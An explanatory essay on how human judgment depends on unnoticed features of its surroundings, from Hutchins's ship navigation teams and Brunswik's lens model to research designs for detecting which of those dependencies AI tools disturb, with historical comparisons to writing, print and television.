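# How human judgment depends on unnoticed features of its surroundings, and which of them AI disturbs

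## What it means for judgment to depend on its surroundings

Judgment means reaching a belief or decision from incomplete evidence, as a doctor does from a set of symptoms or a navigator from a few sightings of the shore. Good judgment depends partly on surroundings, such as the instruments within reach, the colleagues who are listening, and the kind of information that happens to come in, though people usually credit it to the person who made it. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have studied this dependence for decades, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) gives their work a practical use, because AI systems change the surroundings of many people at once.

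In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins (1991) describes a large ship that was entering a harbour when an engineering breakdown disabled an important piece of its navigational equipment. The members of the navigation team had the same training as a minute earlier and the same wish not to run aground, but their routine work gave way to a "rather chaotic search" for another method and another way to divide up the job. The team settled into a good new arrangement, but in the meantime it had lost an ability that anyone watching would have thought belonged to the crew itself.

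The instrument was an environmental dependency, meaning a feature of a person's social or informational surroundings that, if changed, alters the quality of their judgment even though the person has not changed. Everybody on that bridge knew they needed it. A hidden dependency is one that the people relying on it do not notice or would not name. Hidden dependencies cause more trouble because nobody thinks to protect them. Reflection means deliberately examining one's own beliefs, reasons or values, with the possibility of revising them. It has dependencies too, and may go badly in conditions unlike those in which the values formed. An AI-saturated environment is one in which AI systems write, select or answer much of what people read, ask and decide on. Whether such an environment damages judgment depends on which dependencies it disturbs.

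### Simon's scissors

The best-known image of how judgment depends on its surroundings comes from Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist. Economists of his time assumed a decision maker with complete information and unlimited power to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that Simon proposed in 1955 to replace this assumption with a rationality that suits the information and computing power organisms really have, "in the kinds of environments in which such organisms exist". In 1990 he compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose two blades, the structure of the task environment and the person's computing capacity, must work together to cut.

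Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, give an example of how the mind and its surroundings fit together. Someone who has heard of one city but not another guesses that the familiar one is larger. This rule requires almost no knowledge, and it works well wherever people talk more about big cities than small ones. Nothing in the person's mind guarantees that they do. If names became familiar for reasons unrelated to size, the same person using the same rule would make mistakes.

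Their more striking example concerns overconfidence. In many experiments, people who say they are 90 per cent sure of their answers are right noticeably less often than that, and psychologists long considered this a built-in flaw of the mind. Attempts to cure it with bigger rewards or more chances to learn had mostly achieved little. In 1991 Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting drew questions at random from a real environment instead of selecting them, as earlier experimenters had, and the overconfidence disappeared. The likely reason is that people base their confidence on how often a clue has worked in ordinary life, while question-setters looking for interesting items tend to pick cases where the clue fails. Gigerenzer is reporting his own result, which calls for a little caution, but he and Todd also cite a later review of over a hundred studies that supported it.

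Judgment depends on the mind as well as its surroundings. Simon sometimes came close to attributing everything to the environment, as in the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*, which treats an ant as a simple creature whose path looks complicated because the ground is. But his *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) sets out the limits of this idea. A gelatin dessert takes its shape from the mould, and if people were perfectly adaptable, psychologists would need to study only the moulds. People are far less adaptable than that, so nobody can predict what a cook will serve tonight without knowing which recipes the cook has learned. Petracca's *A double-edged metaphor* finds three versions of bounded rationality in Simon's uses of the scissors, one driven by the mind, one by the environment and one adaptive. The adaptive version is the useful one here, because when judgment gets worse,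 either the mind or the environment may have changed, and examining only one of them will not show which.

### How a ship's crew fixes its position

The scissors metaphor describes one person facing one task. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) instead treats a ship's whole navigation team, with its tools, as a single system that thinks. Hutchins began studying navigation aboard US Navy ships in the summer of 1984.

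In open water one person can usually do the navigating. Near land the work exceeds what any individual can manage, and a team of up to ten takes over. Its central task is the position fix, which the team usually repeats every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the cycle aboard the ship that Hutchins calls the Palau:

1. On a signal over the intercom, two pelorus operators, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks that the team has already identified. Each looks through an alidade, a sight that lines up the view with a compass scale, and reads off the bearing, which is the landmark's direction in degrees.
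2. The operators report the numbers over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge. The recorder writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. The plotter sets each bearing on a hoey, a tool like a protractor, and draws a line on the chart through the landmark at that angle. The ship should lie somewhere on that line.
4. The three lines enclose a small triangle, and the team takes the ship to be inside it. Meanwhile another crew member measures the depth of the water, and the team periodically compares the visual fix with radar and other readings.
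5. The navigator and an assistant supervise, interpret the chart and the log, and give orders to the helmsman.

No one person on the navigation team ever knows everything that is going on. The pelorus operator may be thinking only of three digits on a scale. No one works out the trigonometry either, because drawing a line on a chart replaces the calculation. Drawing the line is an example of cognitive offloading. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (Riva, 2025), following Risko and Gilbert, defines this as physical action that changes a task to make it less mentally demanding.

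Two bearings are enough to give a position, but almost any two lines cross somewhere, so a misreading gives a wrong position with no sign of error. A third bearing exposes the error, because the misread line misses the point where the other two cross and the triangle grows. A ten-degree misreading of the bearing to a landmark one nautical mile away puts the line on the chart about 320 metres from the ship.

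The crews needed this check. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams on several ships and recorded surprisingly high rates of error, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of their own mistakes. Someone who saw only the final positions would have thought the crews rarely made any.

The order of promotion is part of the explanation. Novices start with the simplest job, taking bearings, and later move on to recording and plotting them, the same order in which the data travels. Whoever receives a bad number has therefore once done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins remark that the system does not require this overlap and that apparently nobody intended it. They inferred its contribution from observation, with no comparison ship that promoted sailors in a different order, but the inference is plausible. A designer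 could remove the overlap without knowing it. If a machine took the bearings, the labor saved would be obvious immediately, but the loss would show only when the plotters were people who had never taken a bearing.

Automation has caused related problems on ships' bridges. *On Your Watch: Automation on the Bridge* traces the events that led to the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. It argues that automation, besides replacing human work with machine work, creates new ways for errors to occur and delays the crew's chances to detect them.

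Hutchins calls the wider subject cognitive ecology, the study of thinking as part of a web of people, tools and habits that depend on one another. Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, uses a queue as an example. Nobody has to remember who arrived before whom, because people's order in the line shows it. This works only while people share the habit of seeing a line as a queue and agree about where the service is. Reading and writing depend on each other even more closely, since each would be pointless without the other. A change to one part of such a web is therefore likely to affect others.

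Competence is therefore relative to a setting. Traditional Micronesian navigators cross open ocean without charts, sighting islands against the motion of the stars and watching where birds hunt for fish. A Navy plotter would presumably be unable to navigate one of their canoes. Hutchins writes that people make their cognitive powers "by creating the environments in which they exercise those powers". These environments do not always help. In his computer simulations of groups, more communication sometimes made things worse.

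### Cause, support and part

Surroundings can cause good thinking, support it, or be part of it. Each of these claims needs different evidence, but people arguing about AI often switch from one to another.

Years of taking bearings teach a ship's plotter to notice a bad one, and the plotter keeps that ability after moving to another ship. Those years are a cause of the plotter's skill. The chart is a support, which the plotter needs while working, and without it the position fixes get worse within minutes. Damage from losing a support is therefore visible at once. When a cause is lost, people who already have the skill may carry on as before, and the damage appears in those who come after them.

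In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that surroundings are part of thinking, a view they called the extended mind. On their view, a person and an external object that interact with each other can form a cognitive system in its own right. According to Riva, the object must be constantly accessible, the person must automatically endorse what it supplies, and retrieval must be easy. A notebook that someone always carries and never doubts might qualify. LibreTexts' *The Extended Mind* quotes a similar, older puzzle from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who asked whether the mental system of a blind man tapping with a stick stops at his skin or at the stick's handle.

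As Hutchins reads it, the extended mind still has a centre, a brain that sometimes draws on things outside it. His own approach, distributed cognition, assumes no centre. It is a way of looking at cognition and makes no empirical claim that an experiment could refute. *Distributed Cognition*, by Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, accordingly draws the boundary of a cognitive process by how its elements work together, wherever they are. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) takes the extended mind claim further, arguing that AI is becoming a component of the individual mind and that designers should model it as one.

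Perhaps the surroundings are part of the mind, but researchers don't have to settle that to find out whether AI is damaging judgment. A crew that loses its chart navigates worse whether or not the chart was part of its mind. The claims about cause and support are enough, and researchers can test both by changing the surroundings and measuring what happens. Those claims are also enough to describe the risks that worry Gutoreva and colleagues, such as loss of skill and uncritical acceptance of answers.

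### Why dependencies stay hidden

People can tell us only part of what they rely on when they make a judgment. Simon gave one reason for this. He argued that an expert's intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings up stored knowledge that provides an answer. People recognise a friend instantly but cannot list the features that made it possible. Similarly, when Simon's imagined cook says that oven times are "all a matter of experience", she is being truthful but cannot explain any further.

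Groups are in a similar position. On the ship that lost its equipment, much of the new division of labour arose as individuals adjusted to what seemed to be required of them at the time. The team was using its solution before any member could have described it. People who do not know how their arrangement came about will find it hard to say what would break it. It is harder still when the arrangement runs smoothly, because a check that works leaves little trace in the result. Riva, drawing on earlier studies of infrastructure, observes that such systems become visible when they break down.

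The most stubborn obstacle is statistical. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a necessary cause of a disease, comparing the sick with the healthy will miss that cause and find only what makes some people more susceptible. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, for example, such a comparison would make lung cancer look like a genetic disease.

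The same holds for judgment. Suppose some feature of the surroundings, such as a colleague who objects, raises a person's accuracy by an amount *d*, and a share *p* of people have it. The average gain is *pd*, and the variance in accuracy that the feature produces between people is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². When half the people have such a colleague, that variance is *d*²/4. When 98 per cent do, it falls to about *d*²/50. When everyone does, it is zero, although the average gain is then at its greatest. A researcher comparing good judges with bad ones in that last population would find differences in schooling or intelligence, because those still vary, but would have no reason to mention colleagues.

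### AI in the surroundings

AI now supplies variation of this kind in many kinds of thinking. Riva argues that search engines and recommender systems filter and rank information before a person begins to deliberate about it. Language models take over more of the work. Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) describe systems that generate explanations, synthesise evidence, evaluate alternatives and recommend actions, whereas earlier tools mostly took over single functions such as calculation. Both papers are theoretical, and they describe the kinds of thinking involved without measuring the effect on judgment. A count of users would understate the reach of these systems, because someone who has never used a chatbot can still read text generated by one, in an order set by an algorithm, and take advice from a colleague who consulted a chatbot.

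## How to find a dependency that nobody notices

To find a hidden dependency, someone has to change the surroundings and see whether judgment gets worse. Suppose a company wants to know what its managers rely on when they read job applications. It could go about it like this:

1. Name the judgment and the standard of quality. The managers predict how well each applicant would do the job, and the company compares their predictions with scores on a work test that every applicant takes.
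2. List features of the surroundings that might matter, such as whether applicants write their own letters, whether a second manager reads the same file, and how much time each reader gets.
3. Change one feature and hold the person constant. The company could pick half of the letters at random and have an AI system rewrite them. The same managers then read both kinds, or the company assigns managers to one kind or the other at random, so that the two groups are alike on average.
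4. Compare accuracy under the two conditions.

If the managers predict less accurately from the rewritten letters, they were relying on applicants to write their own, even if no manager would have said so.

### Why asking people does not work

The managers may not be able to say what they rely on, although asking them would be much easier. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. The researchers had not been looking for this effect either, but had been trying, without success, to vary the smell of the garments.

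Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people explain their own judgments, they mostly name a plausible cause instead of remembering what happened. Their reports are therefore right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Researchers' hunches may be no better. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected participants to be wrong, but their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The list in step 2 should therefore include features that seem irrelevant. Watching people work, as Hutchins did on ships, is probably a better way to find candidates than intuition.

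In some later work, introspection was more accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between, for example, two homes to rent that differed on nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. The importance people said they had given each attribute correlated with the importance that best fitted their choices, on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two housing studies and 0.57 in a study of films. Participants also described their choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of the same choices, so they seem to have known something that the choices alone did not reveal. But the nine attributes were on the screen. People may be able to report how they weighed attributes they were shown and still not notice the effect of which home came first.

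*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the stocking experiment concerns the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is properly about the process of deciding. That may be right, but a dependency is a cause, so the objection gives no reason to trust self-reports about dependencies.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 language models in late 2023. The participants had first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Features that the survey never asked about, including length, formatting and refusals, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the paper's text-based measures of those qualities. Some of the mismatch between stated priorities and ratings may come from these measures, because people who cared more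 about a quality did favour models that other participants saw as strong on it.

People also misjudge how much they use AI and how much time it saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants. Participants expected to use AI on 33 per cent of a set of simple tasks, but those who were free to choose used it on 47 per cent. Participants also expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so these are average errors and don't show how wrong any individual was.

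Knowing about the problem may make people more cautious. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed workers about AI tools, and the workers reported that the tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any subgroup, perhaps because they remembered the organisation's earlier experiment with 16 software developers. According to Fortune, those developers had expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down.

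### Brunswik's lens model

If people can't report what they rely on, researchers can work it out from their judgments. The standard tool is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that a judge usually cannot observe the thing that matters, such as an applicant's ability or tomorrow's weather, and has to infer it from observable signs, called cues. The cues act like a lens between the judge and the object. A cue's validity is how well it predicts the object in a given environment.

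In an early application from 1955, Kenneth Hammond asked ten clinical psychologists to estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to an inkblot test. He then compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47.

To analyse data like these, researchers fit two models to the same cues. Each is a weighted sum, one predicting the truth and the other predicting the judge's answers. The lens model equation then breaks accuracy into parts:

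*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r* is achievement, or accuracy: the correlation between the judgments and the truth. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.
- *R*ₑ is the predictability of the environment: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks the truth.
- *R*ₛ is the judge's consistency: how closely the judge's answers follow a weighted sum of the cues. Someone who gives different answers to identical cases has a low *R*ₛ.
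- *G* is matching: the correlation between the predictions of the two models. It is high when the judge gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It rises above zero when, for instance, the judge picks up on something useful that the researchers left out.
- The two square roots give the size of those unexplained parts, in the truth and in the judgments.

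Suppose that *R*ₑ = 0.8, *R*ₛ = 0.9, *G* = 0.95 and *C* = 0 for the managers. The second term vanishes, so their accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.68. Applicants then start writing their letters with AI, and every cue in the letters becomes half as informative. *R*ₑ falls to 0.4 and accuracy to 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.34, even though the managers are as consistent as before and give the cues the same weights.

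A change in the surroundings can lower *G* too. Suppose the managers use two unrelated cues, polished prose and specific detail about past work, which correlate with ability at 0.64 and 0.48. Together these give *R*ₑ = 0.8. If the managers weight the cues in that proportion, *G* is 1, and with *R*ₛ at 0.9 their accuracy is 0.72. Now suppose AI makes the polish of people's prose unrelated to their ability, so the first correlation drops to zero. *R*ₑ falls to 0.48. *G* falls to 0.6, because the managers still give most of their weight to a cue that no longer predicts ability, and accuracy falls to 0.26. If they noticed and ignored the polish, *G* would return to 1 and accuracy would recover to 0.43. So a low *G* doesn't prove that a judge has got worse, and a fair amount of the lost accuracy here comes from not noticing the change.

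The starting values in these examples are a little optimistic. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, found an average accuracy of 0.55 across 259 judgment tasks, with *G* at 0.81, *R*ₑ at 0.79, *R*ₛ at 0.80 and *C* at 0.05. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* reports a lower average accuracy of 0.42, ranging by field from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in some other professional areas.

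The unchanged judge is also a simplification. In the field studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, judges were more consistent where the environment was more predictable, with a correlation of 0.52 between *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ. If the managers' consistency slipped to 0.7 as their cues got worse, accuracy in the first example would end at 0.27 instead of 0.34. (The correlation compares different judges in different tasks, so it can't tell us that any one judge would slip in this way.)

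The equation also leaves out constant errors. Because *r* is a correlation, overrating every applicant by ten points doesn't change a manager's *r*. To detect this error, researchers have to compare average judgments with average outcomes.

### Four designs

The lens model breaks down a change in accuracy, but researchers first need a change to study, which they can produce in a laboratory. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They did 150 trials alone, then 300 in which they gave an answer, saw the answer of a biased AI system, and could change their own. They changed their answer on about 33 per cent of the trials where the system disagreed with them and 0.3 per cent of those where it agreed.

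Laboratory experiments can also reveal influences that participants miss. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about a social issue with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards the tool's position, and most of them were unaware of its bias and its influence. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) varied the cues available to 11,091 readers, who judged writers from political paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. Writers seemed more competent and more opinionated when AI had helped them.

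Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence of cause, but their results can overstate or understate how much a feature matters elsewhere. Cues in ordinary life usually overlap, so a person who loses one can often use another instead. Karelaia and Hogarth found some overlap in every field study they classified, while 62 per cent of the laboratory studies used unrelated cues. An experiment that removes one cue from an unrelated set may therefore exaggerate the loss. If AI degrades several overlapping cues at once, such an experiment could also understate the loss.

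A staggered rollout lets researchers study people in conditions closer to ordinary work. Organisations often give a technology to some groups before others, and the groups still waiting serve as a comparison. If accuracy rises from 60 to 66 per cent in the first group and from 60 to 63 per cent in the waiting group, the estimated effect is three percentage points. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, review a rollout of an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents, which raised issues resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The data cover months of real work, but in a single firm and occupation.

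The estimate from a rollout is right only if the groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. The estimate shrinks if workers who are still waiting for the assistant get help from colleagues who already have it. Comparing the groups also can't reveal anything they all lose at the same time, for the reason Rose gave about universal exposures.

In a withdrawal study, researchers take the AI system away from people who have been using it and compare them with people who never had it. The comparison is essential because a drop from the assisted level may mean only that the AI was helping. Riva and colleagues add that a drop immediately after withdrawal may reflect lost motivation or the sudden change of conditions rather than lost ability.

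As people come to depend on a tool, it becomes harder to study what happens when they work without it. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with software developers, randomly assigning each of their tasks to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) reports that more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and that 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Either way, the people and tasks that AI affected most were the most likely to be missing from the results.

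In the fourth design, researchers make some of an AI system's answers wrong on purpose, to separate relying on the system from being right. When every answer is correct, a user who copies them all scores the same as one who checks them all. Even if the system is right on 95 questions out of 100, a perfect checker scores only five points more than a copier, all from the questions the system got wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) used planted errors in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* and found that faulty answers consistently lowered people's accuracy. This design measures how far people rely on the system. The harm in ordinary use also depends on how often the system is wrong, which researchers have to measure separately. Participants who see many planted errors may also become more suspicious than they would be at home.

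### Performance with AI and competence without it

Assisted performance is how well a person does with the AI system available, and retained competence is how well the same person does once it is gone. One can rise while the other falls, so neither is a reliable measure of the other.

Suppose two groups of trainees start out diagnosing 60 per cent of cases correctly. One group practises with AI for three months and the other without. At the end, the first group gets 80 per cent right with AI and 62 per cent without it, while the second group gets 70 per cent right without AI. The trainees who practised with AI are ten points ahead with it and eight points behind without it. Someone who compared only their unaided scores before and after would miss the harm, because those scores rose from 60 to 62.

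The trainees may not notice the difference themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites an experiment in which students who had practised with unrestricted AI did worse in a later exam without it and did not recognise the decline. Productivity figures won't show it either, because they measure performance with AI.

People's ability to work without the system matters when it fails and when they have to spot its mistakes, which depends partly on the same skills. If the system were always available and always right, losing that ability might not matter much. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. A test of current staff can also miss a loss that shows only in newcomers, so researchers would have to compare newcomers who trained under different conditions.

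### How people misread the evidence

Riva and colleagues note that the evidence on AI and judgment mostly measures individual performance over minutes to weeks, and that researchers have largely inferred the effects on organisations from these individual results. A poor score ten minutes after someone loses an AI assistant is not evidence of a lasting change, though it doesn't rule one out.

It is also easy to read too much into surveys. In a survey of 666 people that Riva and colleagues review, frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. AI use may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike effortful thinking may turn to AI more readily. A survey that questions each person only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

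Findings about AI also go out of date. METR's first experiment, from early 2025, found that AI made developers' tasks take 19 per cent longer. When some of the same developers took part again later that year, METR estimated that AI cut the time by 18 per cent, though the margin of error included no effect. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, given who had dropped out. It is wrong to quote the 19 per cent as a fact about current tools. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Shaw and Nave ran their experiments with GPT-4o, and Chen and colleagues' ratings are of models from 2023. Other studies in the field concern systems that classify or recommend and do not generate text. Results about a system's speed or accuracy probably go out of date fastest. Results about what people do with an answer they haven't checked may last longer, since people change more slowly than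 models, but researchers should still repeat those studies with newer systems.

Finally, a study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Suppose people normally answer 70 per cent of questions correctly, and losing some feature lowers that to 68 per cent. An experiment would need more than 8,000 independent answers in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the drop. The small studies that get published tend to be those that found large effects, and this bias has probably inflated published estimates in research on default options.

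### Comparing one feature with another

A group that has found several dependencies will rarely be able to protect all of them equally. Five questions help to rank them.

1. **How many judgments rely on the feature?** Few decisions depend on any particular expert, but almost everyone who reads uses the quality of the writing as a cue.
2. **How large is the effect?** This is the difference in accuracy between having the feature and not having it, preferably from an experiment.
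3. **Do users notice the loss?** The managers who noticed that polished prose had stopped working got much of their accuracy back. People who don't notice carry on as before, and may be just as confident.
4. **Can the loss be reversed?** A ship's crew can replace a chart in a day. Replacing a generation of plotters who have never taken a bearing would take years.
5. **Can something else do its job?** A navigator who loses sight of a landmark may still have radar. A substitute helps less if AI disturbs it too.

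The answers can be combined into a rough estimate. If *n* judgments a week rely on a feature, its loss adds errors to a share *d* of them, a substitute prevents a share *s* of those errors, and the loss lasts *t* weeks, the number of extra errors is about *n* × *d* × (1 − *s*) × *t*. How soon people notice the loss and how easily they can reverse it both affect *t*. Suppose two features have no substitute. The first affects 1,000 judgments a week, and losing it lowers their accuracy by two percentage points. If nobody notices for 50 weeks, the loss produces about 1,000 errors. The second affects 20 judgments a week, and losing it lowers their accuracy by 30 points, but the loss is so obvious that people repair it within two weeks, after about 12 errors. The second loss would get far more attention, and it might deserve it if those 20 judgments were about surgery, because the estimate counts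 errors without considering how serious each one is.

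## What writing, print, television and the internet did to judgment

Long before AI, people feared that new ways of storing and spreading information would damage thinking. Researchers have since tested some of those fears, a few of them by running experiments or by comparing groups that got a technology at different times. The results are the closest thing we have to a track record for predictions about AI.

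### Writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates argues that writing will make people forgetful because they will rely on external marks instead of their own memory. *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) recounts how the opposite belief, that literacy inevitably leads to higher forms of thought, came to dominate. In 1965 the head of UNESCO urged faster literacy programmes to overcome deep psychological differences between oral and literate thought.

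The evidence for such differences came largely from schoolchildren. In Senegal the psychologist Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children to sort pictures or objects into groups. Those who went to school switched more often between sorting by colour and sorting by form or function, and explained their groupings more easily. But they had learned much at school besides reading, so nobody could tell which part of their education had made the difference.

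The Vai of north-western Liberia offered a way to find out. They had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier and taught it to one another without schools or professional teachers. Between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read and write it. During fieldwork from 1973 to 1978 (dates from Spinuzzi 2018, *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*), Scribner and Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults. The tests included sorting and reasoning tasks like those behind the earlier claims. People with more years of schooling did better on them, but people who had learned only the Vai script did no better than people who could not read.

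Scribner and Cole then designed new tests around the Vai's main uses for their script, which were letters, lists of funeral gifts and business records. A letter writer has to make things clear to a reader who is somewhere else, so the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Men who knew the script gave far better explanations, both in speech and in a dictated letter. The script also has no spaces between words, and readers often have to say strings of syllables aloud until they recognize a phrase. Advanced readers were better than anyone else at understanding recorded sentences broken into syllables, but they had no advantage when the breaks came between words.

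Literacy had therefore trained skills close to the ways people used it. The wider improvement in reasoning seems to have depended on school. Scribner and Cole suggest that pupils there get a lot of practice in treating separate problems as examples of one general kind. LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, an account of the work of Cole's laboratory, adds that people without schooling are more likely to treat a hypothetical question as a question of fact. Asked to deduce the colour of bears in some distant place, for instance, a person might reply that they have never been there, which would be a sensible answer in most conversations.

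This evidence is weaker against a more modest claim about literacy. Nobody assigned people at random to learn the script, and Scribner and Cole expected broader effects where people use writing for more purposes than the Vai did. They also compared individuals within one society, where a farmer who could not read still had neighbours who kept accounts and wrote down the by-laws of their associations. Such a comparison can't measure the effect writing has on everyone in a society at once, for the reason Rose gave about universal exposures.

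### Print

Nobody tested readers' judgment before and after Gutenberg, so historians have to infer print's effects on it from documents. Some scholars of the time were uneasy, including the Swiss bibliographer Conrad Gessner, who complained in 1545 of a confusing and harmful abundance of books.

*The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, by the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, makes the best-known case that print improved learning. A scribe who copied a table of star positions by hand usually added new mistakes to the old ones. A printer could produce hundreds of nearly identical copies, so astronomers in different cities could discuss the same figure on the same page, and the printer could correct mistakes in the next edition. Scholars could then build on earlier work instead of spending their lives recovering it. Eisenstein calls the fixity of printed text "a basic prerequisite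 for the rapid advancement of learning", in a passage quoted on the website A Working Library.

Other historians doubted that the change was so sharp. Trettien, in *Grafton 1980*, summarises an early review in which Anthony Grafton objected that texts could circulate in stable form before print. A fifteenth-century author prepared a fair copy for reproduction whether it was going to a scribe or a printer.

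The British historian Adrian Johns went further in *The Nature of the Book*. According to Stallybrass, Johns argues that printed books were no more fixed, reliable or standardised than manuscripts, and most scholars in the field think he has discredited Eisenstein's thesis. Printers corrected pages partway through a run and bound the old sheets with the new, so copies of one edition could differ. Pirates published unauthorised versions, which buyers often could not tell from authorised ones. In Johns's account, readers came to trust print because people worked to make it trustworthy. In London the Stationers' Company, the guild of the book trade, kept a register of who had the right to print what, and the Royal Society later gave natural philosophers a place to record and defend their discoveries. Eisenstein and Johns debated the matter in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, she in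 *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited* and he in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*.

The two accounts conflict less than the argument between them suggests. The press made it easier to compare and correct texts, but also to pirate them. Whether readers got corrected texts or pirated ones depended on the conduct of printers, guilds and learned societies, and readers could see little of that conduct on the page. In lens model terms, the fact that a text was printed was a cue to its reliability, and the validity of that cue depended on institutions. Those institutions took time to develop. The Stationers' Company received its royal charter in 1557, some eighty years after the first press opened in England, and the Royal Society's journal first appeared in 1665. The Company's register also protected its members' monopolies and helped the Crown to censor books.

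### Television

People began worrying about television's effect on young children almost as soon as broadcasting began. Commentators later blamed television for the 1970s fall in average verbal scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Children who watched a lot tended to do worse at school, but their families may also have differed from others in many ways.

*Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) got around this problem by using the uneven arrival of television in American cities. The government licensed commercial broadcasting in 1941, but the war and then a four-year freeze on new licences delayed it in many places. The study used the test scores of more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12 from a 1965 national survey. In a city that got television in 1954, the twelfth-graders had spent their preschool years without it,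 while the sixth-graders had always had it. In a city that got it by 1948, both groups had grown up with it. If early television lowered test scores, sixth-graders should have done worse relative to twelfth-graders in the late city than in the early one.

Each extra preschool year with a television raised later test scores by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, or two points on a test with a standard deviation of 100. The data ruled out a loss of more than about three points for each extra year. The effect on verbal and reading scores was most positive for children whose mothers had not finished high school and those whose families mainly spoke a language other than English.

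Gentzkow and Shapiro explain this pattern by what the children would otherwise have been doing. Television helps a child learn if it teaches more than the activity it replaces, and hinders learning if it teaches less. A programme can therefore help a child who would have had nobody to talk to but hold back one whose parents would have been reading aloud. Consistent with this, the effect was more positive where parents were likely to have spent less time reading to their children. The study covers only preschool viewing of 1950s programmes, so it doesn't show how television affected older children or what effect later programmes had.

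In 1960 one observer expected television to bring an "infinite broadening of the democratic process", but American turnout then fell sharply. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, compared counties that got television at different times. He concluded that by 1970 television had lowered turnout outside the South by 5.6 percentage points in midterm congressional elections, about half of the total decline since the 1950s. Other reasonable versions of his analysis gave figures from 4.1 to 9.5 points, and he urged a great deal of caution about the size of the effect. The effect in presidential years was smaller and may have been zero.

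Gentzkow's evidence suggests that television had this effect because of what viewers stopped reading and hearing, rather than because programmes were biased or stupid. In 1952 people in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have followed it on the radio. They were also less often able to name candidates, especially for Congress. Early television could not replace this coverage, because the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted only fifteen minutes until 1963, and a station whose signal crossed many congressional districts had little time for any one of them. Gentzkow also cites a study of a 1992 newspaper strike in Pittsburgh. Residents who lost their local paper but kept their televisions knew less about the House race than similar people nearby, but just as much about the presidential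 race.

Local political knowledge had depended on newspapers and radio, and few people who bought a television set probably thought they were giving up news about their member of Congress. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* supports this account. When a newspaper opened, turnout rose by about 0.3 percentage points, and most of that effect came from the first paper in a market.

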